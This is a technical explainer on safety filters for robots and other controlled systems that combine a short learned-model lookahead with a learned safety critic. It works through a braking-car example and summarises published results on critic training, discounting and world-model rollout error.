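# Safety filters that combine a short model lookahead with a learned critic

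## What the filter is and why it has two parts

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. At every control step, the controller proposes an action, and the filter either passes it through or replaces it to keep the machine from failing. The controller, called the nominal policy, is trained or designed for a task, such as steering a car to a goal or putting an apple in a bowl, and may not account for safety at all. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compared the arrangement to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver.

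*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a survey of the field, divides the work of any such filter into monitoring, which decides whether the proposed action is dangerous, and intervention, which changes the action if it is. Neither job requires knowledge of the task, so one filter can serve many nominal policies, and a learning algorithm can experiment without wrecking the robot while the filter checks its actions.

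The filters described here monitor the system with two functions, usually both learned. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The safety critic estimates whether the system can still avoid failure from a given state. The filter runs the model forward a few steps and then applies the critic to the last predicted state. Either function could in principle monitor the system alone, but in practice a model's errors accumulate as the prediction gets longer, and a critic is badly wrong in some states. The filter therefore uses the model for the next few steps and the critic for everything after them.

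### A car and a wall

A car is 10.5 m from a wall and drives toward it at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², and it gets a new action every 0.1 s. Its state x consists of its distance to the wall and its speed. The margin l(x) is a number that is negative exactly when x is a failure. Here we can use the distance to the wall as the margin.

The margin describes only the present. A car with a margin of 10.5 m has only 0.5 m to spare if it needs 10 m to stop. Hsu and colleagues make the same point with a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. A filter therefore needs the safety value V(x), which is the worst margin from x onward under the safest behaviour. A negative V(x) means that the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts" (Cao and Bansal, 2026, *When World Models Lie*).

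The car's safest behaviour is full braking. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the exact safety value is the distance to the wall minus v²/10. The value is now 10.5 − 10 = +0.5 m, so if the car brakes at once, it stops half a metre short of the wall. If it coasts for one step first, it is 9.5 m from the wall at the same speed, and the value is −0.5 m. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s.

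The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form a control-invariant set, meaning that from each of them some allowed control keeps the car inside the set forever. Hsu and colleagues define a perfect filter on the largest such set. It passes every action that keeps the next state inside the set and replaces all others. For example, it lets the car coast for a step at 11.5 m out, but not at 10.5 m. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that is optimal behind a perfect filter performs its task as well as the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter therefore doesn't reduce long-run performance, though an imperfect one can.

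Engineers rarely have the exact V. According to Hsu and colleagues, solving for it on a grid works for up to about six continuous state variables, but the simulated robot that Oh and colleagues used produces 40 or 72 numbers at every step, depending on the task. Camera images are even less like a simple state made up of distance and speed. For robots that work from them, builders train a world model, which compresses the images into a compact vector, the latent state, and makes its predictions in that form. In all these cases, a neural network called the safety critic has to approximate V.

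### Predict a few steps, then score the end

Call the present state $x_0$ and the proposed action $a_0$. The filter takes some continuation $a_1, \dots, a_{H-1}$ and applies the model H times, each time computing $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k)$. The number H is the horizon. The filter then computes

$$S = \min\{\, l(x_1),\ \dots,\ l(x_{H-1}),\ V(x_H) \,\}$$

which is the smallest margin on the way or the critic's value at the end, whichever is lower. If S exceeds a threshold (zero, or a small positive buffer), the filter accepts the proposed action. Otherwise it replaces it. Published systems vary nearly every item in this recipe, but most of them keep the outline.

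Suppose the nominal policy proposes to coast, and the filter assumes full braking afterwards. An exact model gives these states:

| Steps predicted | Distance left (margin) | Speed | Exact safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 m | 10 m/s | −0.5 m |
| 5 | 5.9 m | 8 m/s | −0.5 m |
| 16 | 0.125 m | 2.5 m/s | −0.5 m |
| 17 | −0.1 m | 2 m/s | −0.5 m |

A filter that checked only the margins would detect no problem after five steps, with 5.9 m to spare, and would need 17 steps to find the crash. The safety value is −0.5 m from the start and stays there. In general, the safety value satisfies V(x) = min{l(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))}, which is itself a one-step lookahead, and repeating it H times gives the score above with the best possible continuation. So with an exact model and an exact critic, every horizon gives the same result, and a builder would use H = 1 to save computation. Longer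 horizons are useful only because the model and critic have errors.

A learned critic might be 0.8 m too optimistic at 10 m/s and 0.3 m too optimistic at 8 m/s if its training data held little fast driving. After one predicted step, it returns −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3 m, and the filter wrongly lets the car coast. After five steps, it returns −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 m, and the filter rejects the action, because the lookahead has reached a state where the critic is more accurate. If the critic were 0.6 m too optimistic at 8 m/s, five steps would not be enough.

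An error in the model can likewise make the filter wrong even when the critic is exact. For example, a model might assume that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² when they actually deliver 5. After one step of coasting and four of braking, this model predicts that the car will be at 5.98 m and moving at 7.6 m/s. The critic returns +0.2 m for that state, so the filter wrongly accepts the action. A one-step prediction would have given the right answer because it involves no braking.

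The problem is worse when both parts share one error. Many builders train the critic on the model's own predictions, and a critic trained inside the 6 m/s² model would approximate distance minus v²/12. It would score the coasting action at about +1.2 m after either one step or five. No amount of lookahead exposes the mistake, because the model and critic are consistent with each other but both wrong about the car's braking. Cao and Bansal deliberately created this situation by training a world model on a simulated car without slippery ground, then adding a slippery patch that raised the car's speed by half. The earlier latent-state filters they compared did not react enough to the change, and the car hit the obstacle.

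An action's score also depends on what the filter assumes the system will do next. The car example assumed full braking, which is what a recovery policy would do, since it is used only to bring the system back from danger. Some filters instead assume that the nominal policy continues. If that policy tends to coast, even braking now gets a poor score, because one step of braking and four of coasting leave the car 5.7 m away at 9.5 m/s, with a safety value of −3.3 m. Such a filter therefore intervenes much earlier than it has to.

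A filter can also search for the continuation using model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short action sequence with a model, applies the first action, and then plans again. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictive safety filter as a special case of MPC. The filter keeps the first planned action as close as possible to the proposed one, while requiring the plan to respect the constraints and end in a terminal set, a set of states where a controller can keep the system indefinitely. If some safe plan begins with the proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. Wabersich and Zeilinger built their 2018 filter this way, with a terminal set known in advance. For a complicated robot, there may be no known terminal set of useful size, and a learned critic can then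 take its place.

### Critic alone and lookahead alone

At one extreme the filter makes no prediction. A critic that takes both a state and an action can score the proposal directly, so the filter needs no model while it runs. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared this with the smallest possible lookahead. They kept the same critic and either applied it to the proposed action at once or first predicted one step with a learned world model. In one task a simulated humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The result depended on the pre-trained vision network that supplied the latent state:

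| Vision network (not retrained) | Violations per episode, critic alone | Violations per episode, one-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| R3M | 1.88 | 8.14 |

The humanoid averaged 4.98 violations without any filter, so the R3M filter with lookahead was worse than no filter. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the world model, whose predicted images were visibly worse with R3M than with DINO. On a simple simulated car, lookahead only slightly changed the violation counts for both networks. A single bad prediction step can apparently cancel the benefit of a decent critic, so planning fifteen steps ahead calls for caution.

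Filters that work on latent states nonetheless usually look one step ahead. They keep the nominal action if the predicted next state scores above the threshold, and otherwise use the recovery policy. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) objects that these filters rely on the model's nominal prediction both to train the critic and to check actions at run time, without accounting for uncertainty in the dynamics.

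At the other extreme, the filter has no critic. It rolls out the proposed action and then a recovery policy until the system reaches a state known to be permanently safe, such as a standstill. Oh and colleagues tested this against a critic-only filter on a wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Both filters used the same learned recovery policy. While the nominal policy trained, the critic-only filter allowed some violations, but fewer than two common methods without a filter. The rollout filter predicted up to 100 steps and accepted an action only if the robot stopped without a collision in the prediction. It allowed no violations in either task over five random seeds.

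That is the best possible result, but it used the simulator itself as the model, so no prediction error accumulated over the 100 steps. The braking car would need 21 steps to stop after coasting for one, and a learned model would have to stay accurate to within half a metre throughout.

A filter that shortens the rollout without putting a critic at its end loses the safety guarantee. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) reports that, on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, a filter with a 5 s horizon overestimated the set of states from which it could keep the vehicle safe, and then let it fail. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) observes that practitioners often do this anyway, dropping the terminal constraint from MPC when a terminal set is hard to construct, because the controller still works well in practice. Its own filter also certifies safety only over a finite horizon.

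In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much a learned critic helps at the end of a model lookahead. A simulated robot arm with a heavy load and weakened motors had to reach a target without hitting a cylinder. The controller used a known model and planned for the task and safety together, so it was not strictly a filter, but the comparison still applies. From 100 starting positions, plain model predictive control with a horizon of 6 steps (0.24 s) avoided collision in 53% of runs. Adding the learned safety value as a constraint on the last predicted state raised this to 80%. The critic helped most at this short horizon. It raised the rate only from 83% to 84% at 12 steps, and from 84% to 88% at 15 steps. Some runs still ended in collision with the critic, and Wang and colleagues note that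 using a learned value removes the formal safety guarantee.

The clearest full example of the two-part design, with every component learned, is the shield for Atari agents in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023). It rolls a world model forward 15 steps under the nominal policy, then uses a critic to extend the check to 30 steps, because model error would accumulate over a longer rollout. An earlier paper in the same line, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), illustrates the benefit with a robot in a grid world. A short lookahead cannot tell where a conveyor belt leads, but a critic can learn that the belt squares themselves are bad. Across five games, with a single training run for each, the later shield cut violations during training by 21% (Enduro) to 97% (Kung Fu Master) compared with the same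 agent without it. Its critic estimates expected cost under the nominal policy, not V(x).

### What a builder has to decide

The builder first chooses a critic, which can estimate either the worst safety margin or the probability of failure, assuming either the safest behaviour or the policy that will actually control the system. The builder also has to decide where the critic's examples of failure will come from. The next choice is the model. A builder who has a trustworthy simulator can use that, but anyone else has to learn the dynamics and find a way to detect wrong predictions.

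Besides the model and the critic, the filter needs a rule for acting on the score. It can check only the proposed action and switch to a recovery policy if the score is too low, or it can search for a replacement plan that stays as close as possible to the proposal. The first option is simple but abrupt. Searching adds a risk, since planners tend to find actions that look good only because the model or critic is wrong about them. The right lookahead length depends on these choices, on how fast the model's predictions degrade, and on where the critic is reliable.

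Computation time also limits the filter. The car in the example has 0.1 s to make each decision. At 10 m/s, it travels one metre during a delay of that length, but it had only half a metre to spare. A builder testing the filter has to count needless interventions as well as crashes, and has to run the same critic without the lookahead to find out whether the model helps.

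## Training the critic that scores the last predicted state

A critic score of 0.2 could mean a 20% chance of failure or a 20 cm safety margin, so a builder has to decide what the critic estimates before choosing a threshold.

### What the score can mean

The failure critic F(s, a) estimates the discounted chance that the system will fail after it takes action a in state s. Training it requires only a label I(s), which is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one by repeatedly moving the network's output toward the right-hand side of

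$$F(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[F(s',a')]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. A failed state scores 1, and every other state scores γ times the average score at the next step. A state that is certain to lead to failure in n steps therefore scores γⁿ. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, note that the score would be the true probability of failure if γ were 1 and each episode ended at the first violation.

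The safety value V(x) uses the margin l(x) instead of a yes-or-no label, so it also measures how close the system will come to failing. A network can't learn it from the one-step equation V(x) = min{l(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))} alone. Suppose that no state has a margin below −5 m. A network that outputs −5 everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly and is useless. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, point out this problem and solve it with a discount, as most builders do. For the safety value, the discounted equation is

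$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma \min\{\, l(x),\ \max_a V(f(x,a)) \,\}$$

The constant −5 no longer satisfies the equation. If two candidate value functions differ by at most e, their right-hand sides differ by at most γe, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this shrinking of errors guarantees that temporal-difference learning, the usual way to train a critic from its own later estimates, converges.

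*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) solves the same equation inside a world model. Finding the best action usually requires a second network, which learns to output the action the critic scores highest. The filter can then use that network as its recovery policy.

The critic can also learn the value of one fixed policy π. This removes the maximum from the equation, leaving V^π(x) = min{l(x), V^π(f(x, π(x)))}, the worst margin on the path that π follows from x. This value is easier to learn, because a builder can read the worst margin after each state directly from a complete recorded run of π. But V^π(x) is never higher than V(x), so the filter intervenes more often.

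### The value of a fixed policy is a barrier function

Even a poor policy yields a valid safe set, though perhaps a small one. Yin and colleagues prove this by showing that V^π is a discrete-time barrier function. With the sign used here, that is a function B with two properties:

- B(x) is negative in every failure state.
- Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, some allowed action leads to a next state with B(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − c) B(x), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

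The second property lets B shrink toward zero but not cross it. A controller that always picks such an action keeps the state where B(x) ≥ 0, so that region is a control-invariant set.

To prove this, let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the path under π, so that V^π(x₀) is the minimum of l(x₀), l(x₁), l(x₂), and so on. Then V^π(x₀) ≤ l(x₀), so V^π is negative in every failure state. The path from x₁ is the same path without x₀, and removing a number from a list can't lower its minimum, so V^π(x₁) ≥ V^π(x₀). If V^π(x₀) ≥ 0, then V^π(x₁) ≥ V^π(x₀) ≥ (1 − c) V^π(x₀), so the action π(x₀) satisfies the second property.

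The region where V^π(x) ≥ 0 can therefore serve as the terminal set that Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter required in advance. The filter doesn't have to follow π during the lookahead, so it can accept a state from which π would fail, as long as some H-step plan leads safely into the region.

A neural approximation loses the guarantee because the proof requires both inequalities to hold in every state, and a network fits them only approximately, at the states in its training data. If the network assigns even one state a positive value when every action from it leads to a state with a negative value, the system can leave the supposedly invariant set.

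Yin and colleagues restore the first inequality by replacing the critic's raw output with min{l(x), V(x)}, which adds almost no computation at run time. The second inequality has no similar fix, and checking it across all states is a neural-network verification problem that they describe as potentially intractable or inconclusive. They present their critic as a good approximation of a barrier function and rely on experiments with their planner, Neural Shield MPPI, which uses it.

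### What discounting does to the boundary

Discounting makes both kinds of critic too optimistic. In a failure critic, it lowers the scores of distant failures. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the filter rejects scores above 0.2. If the car from the earlier example coasts for one step and then brakes fully, it crashes into the wall 16 steps after the coasting step. A critic applied after the first predicted step returns 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19, so the filter accepts the action although the crash is certain. After five predicted steps, the crash is 12 steps away and the score is 0.28, so the filter rejects the action. A longer lookahead can therefore offset part of the discount.

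Discounting a safety value mixes the present margin into the worst future one, and the present margin is usually larger. After coasting for one step, the car is 9.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and its exact value is −0.5 m. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about +0.19 m if the simulated car can roll past the wall's position and stop there. The filter would then let the car coast even if the network had learned the equation perfectly. With γ = 0.999, the value is −0.43 m.

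A higher threshold can compensate for the discount, but no single threshold is right for every state. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 adds 0.69 m to the value at 10 m/s but only 0.09 m at 5 m/s, where the car stops in half the time. A threshold of 0.69 m would therefore place the boundary correctly at 10 m/s but make the car keep 0.6 m more distance than it needs at 5 m/s. For this reason, builders often start with a low γ, which makes learning stable, and raise it toward 1 during training.

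The distortion is different when the margin is only a label, +1 for safe and −1 for failed, as in many latent-state filters. The discounted safety value n steps before a certain failure is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for any failure more than 68 steps away. In a deterministic system, the safety value also equals 1 − 2F if both critics use the same γ and assume the same behaviour, so a safety value trained on such labels contains no more information than a failure critic.

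In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) avoid the shift by discounting the margin itself. They develop the theory for reaching a target and remark that avoiding one works the same way. For a safety value, the equation would be V(x) = min{l(x), γ max over a of V(f(x, a))}. Multiplying a future margin by a positive number can't change its sign, so the boundary stays where it was. For the car after one step of coasting, this gives about −0.41 m with γ = 0.99. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the discounted margins of a safe path shrink to zero, so every safe state has the value zero and a small fitting error can put it on the wrong side of the boundary.

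The threshold can also come from data. In AnySafe, a user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, and the margin measures how much the current latent state differs from that image. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration. They take the similarity scores of held-out, labelled examples that a user would count as failures, and choose a threshold that catches a given share of them, such as 99.5%. They tested this on a simulated car that saw its surroundings only in images. When they widened the radius that counted as failure from 0.3 to 0.4 and then 0.5 m, changing only the threshold, the average closest approach rose from 0.38 to 0.48 and then 0.57 m.

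However, the guarantee covers the margin, not the learned value that the filter compares with the threshold. The learned recovery policy failed in 8 to 12% of runs that started from states where a safe path existed. Calibrating the value directly would require examples labelled by whether failure was still avoidable, which are hard to get outside a small simulation.

Slow learning can harm the critic far more than the discount does. A one-step update moves information about a failure back by only one step at a time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, instead train a fixed policy's value on longer stretches of recorded experience. Their target is the worst margin over the next n steps or the critic's value at the end, whichever is lower. The filter uses the same formula at run time, but with predicted states instead of recorded ones. In training, n varies at random, and the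 target omits the critic's value with a small probability that grows with n. These omissions make the updates converge without a discount.

They tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and, in one task, avoid a flying ball. The table gives the share of states leading to failure that each critic classed as safe:

| Training target | Flat ground | Rough ground | Flying ball |
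|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49% | 60% | 60% |
| One step, no discount | 47% | 60% | 60% |
| Up to 200 steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

Removing the discount made almost no difference to the one-step critic, so slow propagation must account for most of its errors. When Chen and colleagues applied the critics to recordings from a real robot, the ranking stayed the same but the gap narrowed. The long-stretch critic missed 20% of such states in the balance task and 31% in the ball task, while the discounted one-step critic missed 45% and 72%. In the real balance task, stretches averaging two steps did slightly better than long ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noisy sensors, which make distant events hard to predict.

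### Why a task value cannot do the same job

Many planners already have a critic that could score the last predicted state, because training for the task produced one. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, set its equation beside the safety value's. Leaving out the disturbances that they also model, the task value is

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big]$$

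where r is the reward. The task value adds up rewards over time, whereas the safety value keeps only the worst margin, and in a sum a gain can pay for a loss. Suppose that a car earns 20 points for reaching a loading bay quickly and loses 15 for scraping the wall on the way. The fast route is worth +5, so a planner prefers it to standing still, which is worth 0. The safety value of the fast route is negative however large the bonus is.

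A larger penalty may stop this particular trade, but the task value still combines reward and penalty in one score. A safe plan with low reward can get the same score as a dangerous plan with high reward, so no threshold on the score can reliably separate safe plans from dangerous ones. A task value at the end of a lookahead is therefore useful for choosing among plans that have already passed a safety test, but it can't replace the test.

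Rao and colleagues combine the two with a cap. Their joint value is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, l\} + \gamma \min\{\, r + \mathbb{E}[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \,\}$$

where Q_safe is the safety value of the policy that picks actions by this same Q. Extra reward can't lift the score above the safety value, so a plan that leads to failure scores badly whatever it earns on the way. The method needs a margin scaled to the size of the task returns, since the two now compete inside one minimum. Both values also change as the policy changes, and the convergence proof, which covers finite sets of states and actions, requires the safety value to learn faster than the joint one. With neural networks on simulated control tasks, Rao and colleagues report almost no violations at test time.

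### FAITH, a critic that needs no model at run time

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, published in October, take the opposite approach and keep task and safety in separate networks. Their critic is a safety value that also takes an action as input, and its training target is

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\{\, l(s),\ Q(s',\mu(s')) \,\}$$

where μ is a backup policy that learns to output the action with the highest Q. The next state s′ comes from recorded experience, so training needs no model of the dynamics either.

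An action passes if its score is at least a small margin δ. A filter network learns to map the state and the proposed action to an adjusted action in one forward pass. Its training loss penalises both the size of the adjustment and any shortfall of the score below δ. If no action reaches δ, this loss steers the network towards the action with the least severe predicted failure. The nominal policy trains on the task reward alone, with the filter adjusting its actions.

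Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering protected zones. Over 4,096 episodes, FAITH raised the share of safe episodes from 80.37% without a filter to 99.95%, leaving two unsafe, and the robot kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A hand-designed barrier filter on a simplified robot model achieved the same return and was only slightly less safe, with 12 unsafe episodes.

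In a harder test, a push at the start of each episode often made it impossible for the robot to keep both its balance and its distance from the protected zone. The unfiltered policy was safe in 22% of episodes, FAITH in 85%, and the best hand-designed filter in almost 85%. FAITH's return was lower, because the robot learned to fall away from the zone when it could not stay upright.

These results depend heavily on details of training. In a toy problem where a point mass had to stay between two limits, FAITH was safe in every episode. Cutting the safety penalty in the filter's loss to a quarter reduced the safety rate to 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the filter network with a search over 1,025 random actions, scored by the same critic. The search was 18 times slower and reduced the safety rate in a simulated driving task from 100% to 97%.

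They state that discounting and learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee. Their trials on a real humanoid were demonstrations, with no safety statistics. None of their experiments adds a lookahead to the critic, so whether one would have caught the remaining failures is unknown. But the critic performed well without one, so a filter that also needs a model would have to improve on strong results to justify the addition.

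### A critic for a fixed window

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, also from October, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train the critic to make a narrower prediction, whether a four-legged robot will get through the next W steps without a fall or another event that ends the episode. Recorded runs show whether it did, so the critic can learn from yes-or-no labels without using its own discounted value for the next state. The training loss gives less weight to failures near the far end of the window and penalizes drops in predicted safety along safe stretches.

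Five networks, each trained from a different random start, make the prediction. The filter combines their predictions using conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst part of a distribution. Here that part is the worst 40%, so the score is the average of the two lowest predictions. When the networks agree, this is close to the average of all five. They tend to disagree in unfamiliar states, which lowers the score.

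In simulation, Ju and colleagues compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps while pushing the robot harder than in training. The 25-step window, half a second, was the best compromise. The shortest window led to trouble being detected too late, while the longest was harder to learn and led to too many interventions. However, the paper's list of settings gives a window of 5.

The critic warned of failures an average of 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on rough ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. The flat-ground average is longer than the 25-step window used for the critic's labels, so the critic must often warn before that window begins. The paper also reports an accuracy of about 60% and error rates between 6 and 18%. Those figures can't describe the same set of episodes, so the warning times are easier to interpret.

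Ju and colleagues built one version that scores a state and action together and another that scores the next state predicted by a simulator. On rough ground with strong pushes, the simulator no longer matched the robot's surroundings. The second version then predicted a sharp drop in safety even though the real next state was almost perfectly safe, so the filter corrected actions unnecessarily. The first version worked better under pushes, while the second worked better under frequent action noise.

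A fixed-window critic can also score the last state of a lookahead. If the filter checks H predicted steps and the critic covers the next W, an accepted action should be free of failure for H + W steps. Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari shield covers 30 steps while predicting only 15. Whether H + W steps are enough depends on how long a failure can be inevitable before it happens. If the car coasts for one step and then brakes, it is past the wall at step 17. Five predicted steps and a 10-step window cover only 15, so the filter accepts coasting, and by the time it detects the crash, braking can't prevent it. A 12-step window would be just long enough at 10 m/s but much too short at 20 m/s, where stopping takes 40 steps.

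### Where the training examples come from

These critics all need examples of failure, or at least of states that lead to it. Srinivasan and colleagues collect them in a separate training environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, before the robot starts its real task. Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded data that deliberately includes violations. Chen and colleagues disturb the robot at the start of each episode to push it toward danger.

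Failures also become rarer as the policy improves, and a critic that keeps training on recent experience can become worse at recognizing them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. This oversampling will tend to make the network overestimate risk, so its output no longer matches the real failure frequency.

A failure critic's estimates also depend on which policy was in control when its training examples were recorded. Early in training, a policy may take a cautious action and then a reckless one that causes a crash, so the critic learns to score the cautious action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on runs in which it blocks the actions it scores as too risky, which makes the later behaviour closer to what the filter will allow. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020)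 deliberately trains a failure critic to overestimate the chance of failure.

A safety value is less sensitive to reckless data because its target uses the best next action rather than the recorded one. But the critic then has to score actions that may never have been tried. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the training runs in which the backup policy controlled the robot part of the time. The average safety rate fell from 100% to 84% on the point-mass problem, with large differences between training runs, and from 100% to 98% on the driving task.

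Lookahead makes this coverage problem harder because the filter applies the critic to the states where its predictions end. In the car example, the car in those states is close to the wall, moving fast and braking as hard as it can. A good nominal policy almost never reaches such states, so training only on data from its driving would leave the critic untrained on the states it has to score. To collect the missing data, the builder can interrupt ordinary runs at random moments and let the recovery policy take over, or record runs with random actions. For a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, Agrawal and colleagues recorded 300 human-controlled runs and 1,000 with random movements.

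The critic was then trained entirely on states that the world model predicted from this data. This makes the training states more like those the critic will score at run time, but the critic then shares the model's errors. A filter that searches over many action sequences can reach even more unusual states, so the critic also needs training on the end states of that search, labeled by running the real system or a trusted simulator from each one.

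## Rolling the learned model forward and limiting its errors

The critic scores the state where the lookahead ends, so the score is useful only if the real system would end up close to that state. A learned model makes a small error at each step and then predicts the next step from that slightly wrong state.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that a single predicted step is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that the model moves two nearby states at most L times as far apart in one step. Let $e_k$ be the gap between the predicted state and the real one after k steps. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard argument for how this gap grows. The gap after the next step has at most two parts, the old gap stretched by L and a new one-step error, so

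$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon \quad\text{and therefore}\quad e_K \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1})$$

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes three cases by L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error: the prediction error stays bounded if L is below 1, grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if L is 1, and can grow geometrically if L is above 1. With a one-step error of 1 cm, a 15-step prediction can be off by 4.8 cm if L is 0.8, by 15 cm if L is 1, and by 72 cm if L is 1.2. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), L is usually above 1 for chaotic systems and for robots that push or grasp things.

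The braking car has an L slightly above 1, because an error in its speed becomes an error in its distance one step later. The earlier model that overestimates the brakes mispredicts the distance by half a centimetre after one step of braking, 8 cm after four steps and 1.1 m after 15.

Training the model over several steps can slow this growth. A model trained only on single steps never receives its own inaccurate predictions as input during training. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) fed the model's output back into it for several steps during training and penalised the error at every step. On Reacher, a simulated arm task without safety constraints, the planner reached the goal in 83.5% of episodes with this training and 24.5% with single-step training.

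Another option is to train a network to directly predict the state K steps ahead. *Beyond Myopic World Models* shows that this can beat step-by-step prediction over long horizons, but notes that the network then has the difficult task of learning the combined effect of K actions. The network also would not predict the intermediate states, whose margins a safety filter needs to check.

### Noise, ignorance and the two usual models

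A prediction can be wrong because the world is random, as when a gust of wind hits a drone (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the training data contained nothing similar (epistemic uncertainty). More data removes only the second kind of error. A filter should handle the two differently. It can leave a safety margin for noise of a known size, but nobody knows how large the margin should be in situations unlike the training data.

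When the state is a short list of measured numbers, the usual choice is a probabilistic ensemble. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe how it separates noise from uncertainty caused by missing data. Several networks, often five, each train on a different resampling of the data and predict a mean and covariance for the next state. The covariances estimate the noise. The means agree where data was plentiful and tend to differ where it was missing, so their disagreement estimates the uncertainty from missing data.

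The common way to roll an ensemble forward is to pick one network at random for each step and sample from its prediction. This mixes the networks' disagreement into the noise, so the predicted futures spread out much more than the real ones. Infoprop, a method from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), separates the two. It combines the networks' predictions into one estimate of the real system's behaviour and rolls that forward, while keeping a running total of the information lost to disagreement. The rollout stops when a single step is too uncertain or the total gets too high.

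The most common kind of latent world model for robots with cameras comes from the Dreamer family of learning algorithms. It has an encoder and a transition network. The transition network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. When the next image arrives, the encoder uses it to correct the prediction. During a lookahead there are no future images, so the transition network runs without correction.

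An ensemble is harder to build for a latent world model because the meaning of the latent state changes while the model trains. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, avoided this problem by training the world model first, then training a separate, small ensemble to predict its next latent state. They acknowledge that this ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

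An ensemble's disagreement in latent space can also fall while the model's error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated movement tasks and rolled them forward for 50 steps. They ran the same actions in the simulator to measure the real error. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to its normal level, while the predicted body positions kept getting worse. The transition network seemed to pull the rollout back toward latent states that were common in training, regardless of where the robot would actually have gone. The evidence for this pull comes from two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a firm finding. When the ensemble worked on measured states instead of latent ones, rollouts from unfamiliar states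 became unstable and the disagreement stayed high.

Seo and colleagues show an extreme case with a simulated car whose world model had never trained on images of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the imagined car drove into that region, the model moved it to a safe place in the next frame. A filter that checked only the last predicted state would miss the error, because that state looks familiar and safe. The filter therefore has to check the model's uncertainty at every step.

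### How a search finds the model's mistakes

A filter that checks one proposed action is exposed to any error the model makes about that action. A planner that compares many action sequences and keeps the best is more vulnerable, because errors that make a sequence look better also make the planner more likely to choose it, a problem known as model exploitation.

Suppose every available plan has a true safety value of −0.5 m, and the predicted values have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A single plan then has about a 5% chance of getting a positive score. If the planner compares 100 plans with independent errors, it has a 99% chance of finding and choosing one with a positive score. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so the real effect is weaker, but a larger search is still more likely to find a harmful error.

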